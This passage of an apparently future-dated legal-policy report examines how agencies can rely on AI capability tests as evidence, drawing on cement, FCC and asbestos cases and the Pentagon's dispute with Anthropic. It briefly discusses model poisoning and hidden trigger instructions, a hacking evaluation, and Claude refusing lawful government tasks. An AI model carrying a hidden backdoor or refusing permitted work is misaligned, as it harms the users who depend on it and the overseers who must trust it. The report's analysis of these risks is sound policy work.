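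These arguments are much stronger for hiding the test questions than for hiding the whole framework. Writing for Cato in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that some details should stay classified but sees no reason to conceal the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. If an agency later relied on a score from the NSA's tests, it would be hard for the company to show that the score was wrong and for a judge to know what it meant.

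### Using shared results against the company

Suppose OpenAI gives CAISI early access to a model, CAISI finds that the model can break into hospital networks, and the FTC asks for the results. No general rule prevents the FTC from using them, since the APA lets agencies consider almost any evidence. To block their use, OpenAI would have to rely on its agreement with CAISI or on a statute.

The June order allows for such agreements by making the government's access subject to appropriate "use, and nondisclosure requirements". These could include a promise not to use the results for enforcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework contains that promise. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so OpenAI would want the promise in a contract.

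The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Act restricts only disclosure, so an agency can still read the secrets and act on them. Its decision may then rest partly on data it cannot publish.

Congress can settle in advance whether test results may be disclosed, as it did for pesticides. The EPA says it cannot withhold confidential business information when a statute specifically requires disclosure, and the pesticide law has special provisions on the methods and results of tests on registered products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker might be entitled to compensation if the EPA disclosed trade secrets submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it then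 knew the EPA might disclose them. An AI agency should likewise state its disclosure terms before it accepts any results.

If the government can freely use shared results for enforcement, companies have a reason to share less or test less thoroughly. If it can't, officials may learn of a serious danger and be unable to act on it. Congress tried a compromise in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act barred the government from using shared information about cyber threats to regulate a company's lawful activities, but let agencies use it to help write general security rules.

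An agency can also use the shared result as a lead, unless the agreement forbids that too. If its contractor repeats the hospital attack using the model on sale, the agency can cite the new test and leave out the confidential one. This works only for abilities that users can access despite the safeguards.

Fear of the government might make companies cooperate more, as the limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggests. But a company that gives access out of fear may still avoid running or writing up the tests most likely to hurt it.

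### Making a result reviewable

An agency should prepare its evaluation results for a reader who wants to prove them wrong. For the Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra, that would involve six steps.

1. **Fix the version.** The agency gets OpenAI to confirm in writing which version the institute tested and how it differs from the one on sale. If OpenAI updates the model, the agency repeats some of the runs.
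2. **Keep the logs.** It saves the transcript of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
3. **State the settings and known limits.** It records the tools, the token limit and the state of the safeguards. It also reports the missing security team and the setup error itself, before OpenAI can.
4. **Seek expert review.** People who did not run the test check the transcripts and the conclusions, and the agency keeps their criticisms.
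5. **Disclose the basis.** OpenAI, and the public if the agency is making a general rule, get the evidence early enough to respond.
6. **Answer comments.** The agency replies to every objection that could change the result, and does so before it decides.

Reviewers will often disagree, but this doesn't necessarily prevent an agency from relying on the results. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to rely on the reasonable opinions of their own qualified experts when specialists disagree. The agency still has to address the opposing experts' points.

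Judges can review a test of a model without understanding everything inside the model. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that agencies using machine learning to write rules can often satisfy a court with data on how they designed, trained and tested a system. It says judges may still struggle because nobody can explain how the system reaches a particular answer. By contrast, a court had no trouble following a conventional model of a whale population in Alaska, since each variable, such as deaths from killer whales, stood for something real. Zero Energy is more like the whale model, because a judge can understand a simulated network and check whether GPT-6.2 Astra got in, even though nobody can fully explain why it chose each step.

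### The duty to disclose studies

The fifth step comes mainly from *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a D.C. Circuit decision. In December 1971 the EPA limited the dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It relied partly on tests that a contractor had run over two days at a plant in Pennsylvania, but did not release the details of those tests until April 1972.

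The contractor had reported 0.202 pounds per ton in one test, but an engineer, Ralph Striker, then calculated that the figure should have been about 0.404. If he was right, a plant the EPA had used to show that the limit was achievable had exceeded it. The agency put his analysis in the record but never replied to it. The court sent the case back, holding that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

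The manufacturers also complained that no sample had lasted more than 30 minutes, although the rule measured two-hour averages, and that someone had poured liquid from one run into a beaker from another. The court wanted the EPA to explain the difference in timing. For mistakes like the one with the beaker, the manufacturers had to show that the mistake could have affected the results. OpenAI would similarly have to explain why the setup error on Zero Energy mattered, and the agency could answer by correcting the error and rerunning the test.

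Partial disclosure can be as damaging as late disclosure, as the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) shows. In 2004 the FCC wrote rules for companies that wanted to provide internet access over power lines. Amateur radio operators feared interference. The FCC relied on five field studies by its own staff, but released them only after adopting the rules, with parts blacked out. One heading still visible was "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL", a reference to high-frequency signals from the power lines.

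The FCC claimed that the missing parts were internal opinions it had not relied on. The judges read them privately and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods. They ordered the FCC to release the studies for comment. Judge Rogers wrote that an agency may decide which parts of a study to believe, but it may not rely on the study and hide the parts that might count against its position.

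The FCC also lost over its handling of contrary studies, a problem that could easily arise with AI tests. It had assumed that signals from power lines weaken quickly with distance. Three studies by the British communications regulator suggested that they weaken more slowly, and the FCC dismissed them in one sentence. The court required a proper explanation. A US agency that dismissed a contrary test by the UK's AI Security Institute without properly explaining why would also risk losing in court.

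The FCC released the missing pages in May 2009 after another Freedom of Information Act request, according to ARRL (2009), the radio operators' association. It had adopted the rule more than four years earlier.

The duty has limits. A challenger must show that it had something useful to say about the hidden material, and the duty covers only studies that the agency relies on. Judge Tatel noted in a separate opinion that an agency can therefore leave a staff study out of the record by not relying on it. Doing so may leave the agency with too little evidence, and a thin record became an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Most importantly for AI, the court did not decide what happens when an agency has a good reason for secrecy, because the FCC had not claimed that publishing the studies would reveal trade secrets or endanger anyone.

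The rule may not last. Judge Kavanaugh, who is now on the Supreme Court, went along with the order in 2008 only because precedent bound him. He wrote that *Portland Cement* "stands on a shaky legal foundation", because the APA requires notice of a proposed rule but does not mention disclosing studies. Brooker (2020) notes that some law professors agree. Tatel's reasoning would be harder to overturn, because it rests on a different part of the APA, which requires courts to review "the whole record". An agency would be unwise to withhold a study in the hope that the Supreme Court will overrule *Portland Cement*.

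Both cases concerned general rules. A company that faces an individual order has to rely on the statute or on due process instead. After the President ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms on security grounds, the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence.

### Information-quality rules

The Information Quality Act of 2000 required the White House budget office to write guidelines on the quality of information agencies publish. Under those guidelines, outsiders should be able to reproduce influential scientific results, and anyone affected can ask the agency to correct an error. Courts have mostly refused to let people sue under the Act. OpenAI could still use a correction request to put its objections to a published evaluation in writing, and the agency would look careless if it ignored them.

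The guidelines apply to information that agencies distribute to the public, so they hardly affect a test that stays secret. They also exclude individual adjudications. But they contain a useful rule that an agency publishing a result while withholding the data behind it must check the result especially rigorously and record which checks it made.

President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, goes further by directing agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review, and to publish the data and models behind influential findings. The White House science office, which Kratsios heads, issued guidance that June, and agencies produced plans for carrying it out. The order makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and companies cannot sue to enforce it, but a company could quote it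 against an agency that relied on a single unreviewed test. That would be especially awkward for CAISI, whose officials were due to report to Kratsios, among other advisers.

### When publishing the test is dangerous

A full record of a hacking test may contain working attacks, and a full record of a biology test may contain instructions for making a virus. Publishing either could cause the harm the agency is trying to prevent. But if the agency withholds too much, a court may be unable to tell whether the evidence supports the decision.

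Much of what a court needs is safe to publish. Reporting that "GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs with its safeguards off" would not help an attacker, nor would listing the test's weaknesses. The agency can therefore publish a summary with the scores, the settings, the number of runs and the reviewers' doubts, and withhold the transcripts and the test questions. A court faulted the FCC partly because it hid its staff's cautions. An agency that removed only dangerous instructions would have a much better justification.

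The withheld material can go into a protected annex. This is fairly easy in a case against one company, because the company already has the model and could probably produce the same outputs. The agency can show the annex to the company's lawyers and experts if they agree to keep it secret, or if they hold security clearances where the material is classified. Using an annex is harder when the agency is making a general rule, because rivals, academics and the public can all comment, and the agency cannot show dangerous instructions to everyone who asks. An independent body could confirm that the annex supports the summary, much as STREAM recommends for company reports, but commenters would have to trust that body.

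As a last resort, a judge can read the annex in private, as the judges did with the FCC's studies. This works well for checking whether an agency has hidden something embarrassing, but poorly for finding technical errors. In the cement case, an engineer working for the other side found the disputed figure, which a judge reading the contractor's report alone would probably have missed. Some courts appoint their own expert to help, which would reduce this problem if the expert knew enough about AI testing.

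Secrecy about hacking tests may also be temporary. Once software makers have fixed the flaws a model exploited and users have installed the fixes, the agency can release much more of the transcript. Human biology can't be patched like software, so an agency that relies on a virology test may have to defend parts of its record in secret for as long as the restriction lasts.

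## Matching the measure to the strength of the evidence

A record that justifies one measure may be far too weak to justify another. If a statute let an agency question OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, the Zero Energy runs would justify doing so, but they would not justify taking the model off the market.

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) does not cover AI models, but it shows this difference because Congress set two thresholds in the 1976 law. The EPA could make companies test a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, but it could restrict a chemical only if it "presents or will present" such a risk.

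### Enough to require a test

The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988) concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a chemical used to make other industrial chemicals. About 400 workers handled it, but no consumers did. In 1986 the EPA ordered companies to test it on animals. The companies objected that their workers wore gloves, and that the EPA first had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

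The EPA's evidence was thin. It admitted that one of its main animal studies was not good enough for estimating the risk to people. The animals had received 10 to 30 times the dose that the agency expected a worker to get from a spill. The EPA also pointed out that EHA resembles valproic acid, which harms embryos. Some of its best evidence of exposure came from the industry's own survey about gloves, in which a quarter of the companies reported occasional skin contact.

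The court upheld the order. Chief Judge Wald wrote that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that workers were exposed to EHA and that it was toxic enough to put them at unreasonable risk. A hunch was not enough, but the risk did not have to be probable. If the EPA needed good low-dose data before it could require a test, it would have to wait until the government paid for a study or someone else published one. In *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the Third Circuit likewise upheld a testing rule for chemicals that the EPA did not have enough evidence to regulate.

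Under a similarly worded AI law, an agency could treat the Zero Energy runs like the high-dose animal studies. OSHA lost the Benzene case because of the gap between high and low doses, but here a similar gap would be the reason for ordering more tests, such as a rerun with the safeguards on. Under what the court called a "see-saw" approach, the EPA also asked for less evidence of exposure when its evidence of toxicity was stronger, as long as both met the minimum. If an AI agency did the same, 12 successes in 12 runs might mean it needed only modest evidence that users can get past the safeguards.

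Wald deferred to the EPA's reading of the statute under *Chevron*, which courts can no longer do. But in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit interpreted a similar phrase, "may present substantial danger", for itself in a case about the federal hazardous waste cleanup law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the court required that the risk be serious and real, but it need not be certain. So an agency may not need deference to persuade a judge that "may" sets a lower standard.

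### Not enough for a ban

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, decided by the Fifth Circuit in 1991, nobody seriously doubted that asbestos can kill. The EPA had spent ten years on the subject, and a panel it appointed had reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million.

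At the time, TSCA required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The EPA had compared the effects of a ban with those of no further regulation, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. Judge Smith wrote that the agency had to consider each option, starting with the mildest, and could not "simply skip several rungs". The EPA did not have to try each option before choosing a stricter one, but it needed evidence for rejecting the milder ones.

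The court also objected to the cost. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128–227 million, or at least $43 million each. The EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, a period its calculations did not cover. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits can tip a close case, but not that they can justify any cost, however high. An AI agency would face the same objection if it relied on the risk of a catastrophe whose likelihood it had never tried to estimate.

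The EPA's case was strongest for brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits, and Smith was tempted to uphold that part. But a study the EPA had commissioned left open whether the substitutes would be safe, and the EPA had not compared the lives saved from asbestos with the lives lost in crashes. Substitutes raise the same problem for AI models. Restricting GPT-6.2 Astra could make attacks more likely if hackers and ordinary customers switched to a model with weaker safeguards. The agency imposing the restriction would not have to test every rival model, but it would have to address credible evidence that OpenAI submitted about one.

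A few bans survived, including those on flooring felt and new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the EPA failed to ban asbestos, people long thought the act had no practical force.

When Congress rewrote much of the act in 2016, it removed the "least burdensome" requirement, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Congress Passes Landmark TSCA Reform Legislation* (2016) explains. It also addressed what Issues in Science and Technology's *A Second Act for Risk-Based Chemicals Regulation* calls a catch-22, in which the EPA needed information about a chemical before it could demand the tests that would produce it. Under the US Congress' *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), the EPA can order a test because it needs the result to evaluate a risk. It must explain that need and usually start with simpler screening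 tests. The EPA still considers costs when it chooses a restriction, but not when it judges the risk.

The changes did not make weak evidence acceptable. In 2024 the EPA prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride that it had examined and put strict controls on the other 13 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The Fifth Circuit threw out the rule and the underlying finding of unreasonable risk in September 2026, finding that substantial evidence did not support the EPA's analysis (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). Two months later, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the same court left a new asbestos ban in force only because none of the challengers had standing to sue, and it did not consider the evidence for the ban.

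### A ladder for AI

No US statute gives an agency a full range of measures for AI models. If one did, the agency could match each measure to the strength of its evidence roughly as follows.

| Measure | Example for GPT-6.2 Astra | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | OpenAI hands over its safeguard tests and misuse records | One credible test that gives a reason for concern |
| Further testing | OpenAI repeats the Zero Energy test with safeguards on | A demonstrated ability, and a more-than-theoretical chance that users can reach it |
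| Warning | The agency tells network operators which defences failed | A reproduced result, and something useful the operators can do about it |
| Required safeguard | OpenAI blocks more hacking requests or checks who its users are | Red-team findings that current safeguards fail, and tests showing that the new one works |
| Temporary restriction | Only approved defenders can use the model for 60 days | A serious harm that could happen before a safeguard is ready, and a plan for using the time |
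| Withdrawal | OpenAI stops offering the model | Evidence of ability, access, marginal risk and likely misuse, and reasons why milder measures would fail |

The person at risk from a drum of EHA can read on its label that they should wear gloves. But the user of an AI model that can hack may be the attacker, and a label describing the model's abilities would promote it to attackers. The warning has to reach the people who defend networks, and the agency has to word it so that it helps them more than it helps attackers.

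The ranking of the measures is also only approximate. A safeguard that blocks a lot of legitimate programming could do more harm over a year than a two-week pause. The June 2026 order was supposed to restrict only foreign access, but it shut down two models for everyone, so an agency should judge a measure by its likely effect. If a company has released a model's weights, withdrawing the model will not remove the copies people have already downloaded. An agency worried about an open-weight model therefore has to consider the stronger measures before the release, when it has the least evidence.

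TSCA deals with a similar problem for new chemicals. A company must notify the EPA before making one, and the EPA must reach a conclusion about its risk. If there is too little information for a reasoned evaluation, the EPA must restrict the chemical while the company develops more information. Missing evidence therefore holds back the company, whereas for a chemical already on the market it mostly limits what the agency can do. Congress could apply the same rule to unreleased AI models. Delaying them would disrupt fewer people than restricting released models, since nobody outside the company would depend on them yet, but the public would miss any benefits in the meantime.

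### When a pause pays for itself

Courts have described the test for an unreasonable risk as a balance. The severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, must outweigh the harm that the regulation does. Suppose that pausing a model would cost $200 million and would halve the chance of an attack causing $50 billion in damage. If *p* is the chance of the attack without the pause, the pause is worth its cost when

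*p* × 0.5 × $50 billion > $200 million

or when *p* is more than 0.8%.

This calculation is useful because the agency only has to give good reasons for thinking that *p* is above 0.8%, rather than claim to know *p*. But this threshold depends heavily on what the agency includes in the calculation.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Defenders lose a tool that would have prevented $300 million in damage | 2% |
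| Attackers can use rival models, so the pause cuts the chance by only a tenth | 4% |
| Both of these | 10% |
| The attack would cause $5 billion in damage instead of $50 billion, with nothing else changed | 8% |

The effect of rival models is probably the easiest to underestimate. A pause may also only delay the attack, so it is much more useful if somebody uses the time to repair the safeguards or fix the software that attackers would target.

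Errors in the estimate of *p* are harder to handle. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1.1%, so the pause passes. But nearly all of that average comes from the less likely value, and a court that followed *Gulf South* would want to know where the 10% figure came from.

The calculation also compares the pause only with doing nothing, which was the EPA's mistake with asbestos. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $50 million and cut the chance of the attack by 40%. It would pay for itself if *p* were at least 0.25%. Choosing the pause instead would cost another $150 million and prevent only another 10% of the expected harm, so the extra cost would be justified only if *p* were above 3%. If *p* is 1%, the pause is better than doing nothing but worse than the safeguard. EU law makes a similar comparison through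 its principle of proportionality.

### How high the bar should be

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments make it harder to learn about AI risks when they insist on strong evidence before regulating. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 aims for process regulation, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

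They also distrust the existing evidence because companies fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. They add that a clean record can mislead, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same 95% limit applied to a model that fails every run.

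Casper and colleagues were responding to several advocates of evidence-based AI policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to understand AI's marginal risks before they departed from existing rules. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complain that five of those seventeen had undisclosed ties to industry. Such ties are a fair reason to check the seventeen's evidence, but they do not refute the argument.

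The advocates' best reply is that their standard is for highly committal policy, and a demand for documents hardly qualifies. Bias in the evidence also doesn't show that any particular danger is real. An agency that restricts a model by mistake takes a useful tool away from everyone, as the asbestos ban might have done with brakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, go further and reject probability estimates for the risks of human-level AI because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. The same objection applies to *p* in the calculation above, though less strongly for hacking, which has a long record of attacks and their costs.

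Some opponents of process rules worry that paperwork requirements will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information collected persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that officials will act on the information for proper reasons.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, criticizes discretionary vetting because, after the June order, AI companies and the businesses that depend on them could not tell what would make a model too dangerous or safe enough. He wants Congress to set parameters that apply only to significant risks. In his view, raising or lowering the threshold achieves little if officials can keep it secret and change it.

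The best reply to Londoño is that a dangerous model may appear before Congress has agreed on a definition of danger. A statute could let an agency impose an emergency restriction on limited evidence, but have the restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless the agency published its reasons and added enough evidence to meet a higher standard. Officials could still misuse this power, but they could not keep a model off the market indefinitely without defending the decision in court.

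## How two courts reviewed the government's claims about Claude

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026 after a contract dispute, and neither side based its case on a capability evaluation. The two court rulings still matter to agencies that want to use one as evidence, because both courts had to review the government's claims that an AI model was a risk to national security. A district court in San Francisco found the government's evidence inadequate in August, but an appeals court in Washington found it ample a month later.

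US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused.

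On 27 February, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two supply-chain laws, section 3252 and FASCSA. Anthropic could challenge the use of section 3252 in an ordinary district court, but Congress requires challenges under FASCSA to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Two courts therefore reviewed nearly the same decision.

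### The four-page memorandum

Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, dated the memorandum 2 March, one business day after the posts.

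Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become more hostile in the press.

The government's claim that Anthropic could control Claude remotely did not hold up. Two Anthropic executives said in declarations that once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon, the model stays the same, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, switch it off or see what users type into it. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before anyone used it. The government offered no evidence to contradict the executives.

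The government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Their remaining worry was model poisoning, in which Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude.

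The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This left only its distrust of Anthropic to distinguish Claude from the competing models that the Pentagon was willing to buy. An agency that restricts one model because of a test score could also struggle to justify singling it out if it had never tested the alternatives.

Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's own tests. Before the department uses a new Claude model, testers give it tasks like the ones it will do in practice and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. It might have found such evidence, because tests are poor at proving that a model lacks something, and testers might never trigger a hidden instruction that responds only to one unusual phrase. The Pentagon could have planted such an instruction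 in a similar model and checked whether its usual tests caught it. If they hadn't, that would have been good evidence that poisoning was possible, but it would have applied to every supplier, so it would have supported a rule for all of them better than excluding one.

### Why the designation failed in San Francisco

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, such as hacking, rather than at a company's open position on contract terms. The government argued that Anthropic was so hostile that it might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing in the record to support that inference. Anthropic had argued politely for months and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

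The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law required. Hegseth had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He wrote the required sentence, but the record contains no discussion of any alternative, even the obvious one of no longer buying Claude. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

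The government's lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing rules were not enough because Claude could still reach the Pentagon through a subcontractor. This may have been the best argument for using a supply-chain law, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it. Lin pointed out that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

Applying the *State Farm* test, Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious because the stated reasons contradicted the evidence and looked like a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result before anyone wrote the analysis, which suggested pretext. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance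 after 18 months of vetting and had never recorded a supply-chain concern.

Lin considered some evidence from outside the administrative record. She used one executive's declaration as background on how Claude works, because the record did not explain that, and Michael's email as evidence of bad faith. She would have reached the same result without either. Still, if an agency's record does not explain the technology, the judge may rely on the company's explanation.

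The judge also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Good technical evidence would help an agency defend against such a claim only if the agency could show that it would have taken the same action without the criticism. That is much harder to show when officials call a company "radical left" on the day they restrict its product.

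In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Uncertainty about a supplier's restrictions is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's order left the Pentagon free to do, but a weaker reason to label the supplier an adversary.

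### The right to see the evidence and reply

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving a person or company of liberty or property without due process of law. Damage to a company's reputation alone usually does not trigger this protection, but a company can claim it if the government also takes away a legal benefit, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Courts then weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the government's reasons for not following a fuller procedure.

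Lin found a serious risk of a mistake because the memorandum's main claim rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected, but nobody had shown the company the claim before the designation. She cited *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy uses for training. A government committee reviewed the purchase on security grounds, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls could send the committee its arguments, but officials never told it what evidence they were relying on, so it could not address their concerns.

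The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the planned order and a chance to respond to the unclassified evidence, though officials could keep classified evidence secret. A statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the court held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. A company facing an AI export order might make the same argument, since the export statute also keeps courts from reviewing most of the merits.

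On 18 August, nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied the same principle to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court sent the matter back for a proper procedure but left the listing in place in the meantime. A company can therefore win on notice and still remain restricted. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because she had found that it also violated the substance of section 3252.

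In a real emergency, the government may act before hearing from the party affected, for example if a suspected terrorist group could move its money as soon as it heard of a plan to freeze it. Lin saw no such emergency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it had time to hear from Anthropic about the risk of a poisoned version. It also gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove the versions they were using.

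An agency that discovered a working jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra would have a better case for acting urgently, because attackers could use the jailbreak while OpenAI was writing a reply. The agency would have to record its specific reason for urgency when it acted. It would gain little by withholding the evidence from OpenAI, which is best placed to block the jailbreak. It could send the company the transcripts the same day and revise the order after reading the response.

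### The appeals court's reading of the other statute

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, both judges ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), over a dissent by Judge Henderson, who wrote *Ralls*.

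The two supply-chain laws look similar, but some of their differences helped the government in Washington.

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | FASCSA (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
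| Milder measures | The official must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |

Katsas read "manipulate" broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the majority's definition as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". The majority defined "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The court looked at what Anthropic does to Claude and considered the company's motives irrelevant.

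The D.C. Circuit found enough evidence of this kind of risk, most of it undisputed. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas had also left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

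These incidents seem less serious in Lin's account. She describes Claude's refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and her record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The concern about the military operation came from one Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

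The Pentagon could have tested the appeals court's concern by giving its own version of Claude 1,000 lawful military tasks and counting the refusals. With no refusals, it could have been 95% confident that the model would refuse fewer than about three in 1,000 tasks of that kind. If there had been 100, Anthropic would have had trouble calling the problem hypothetical. The Pentagon won without such a test because the statute requires only a "risk" and the court deferred to the Pentagon's judgment. But a company that expects a similar accusation could run the test itself and submit the result when it gets a chance to reply.

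Under the ruling, a company's safeguards can also count against it. In the June export order, the government treated Claude's safeguards as too weak, while in this case it complained that Claude's restrictions might be too effective. These positions are compatible because they concern different users, but a developer's published account of how it limits its model could become evidence for either.

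Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) said in a court filing that it received the notice on 4 March and the determination itself on 19 March. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

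### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the statute differently from the majority. She thought Congress wrote it to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception, as CCIA explains. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Almost any software company that enforces its licence terms might then count as such a risk.

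The question is fairly close. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. But Congress had limited the older law to an "adversary" and then chose "any person" for this one in 2018, which supports the majority. Henderson seems to have the better argument about the law's purpose, and the majority a respectable one about its wording.

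An agency with a capability evaluation should hesitate before relying on the broad reading. That reading would make the legal finding easier, but the agency would still need evidence about control over the product, which the Zero Energy runs did not test.

### Statute, record and deference

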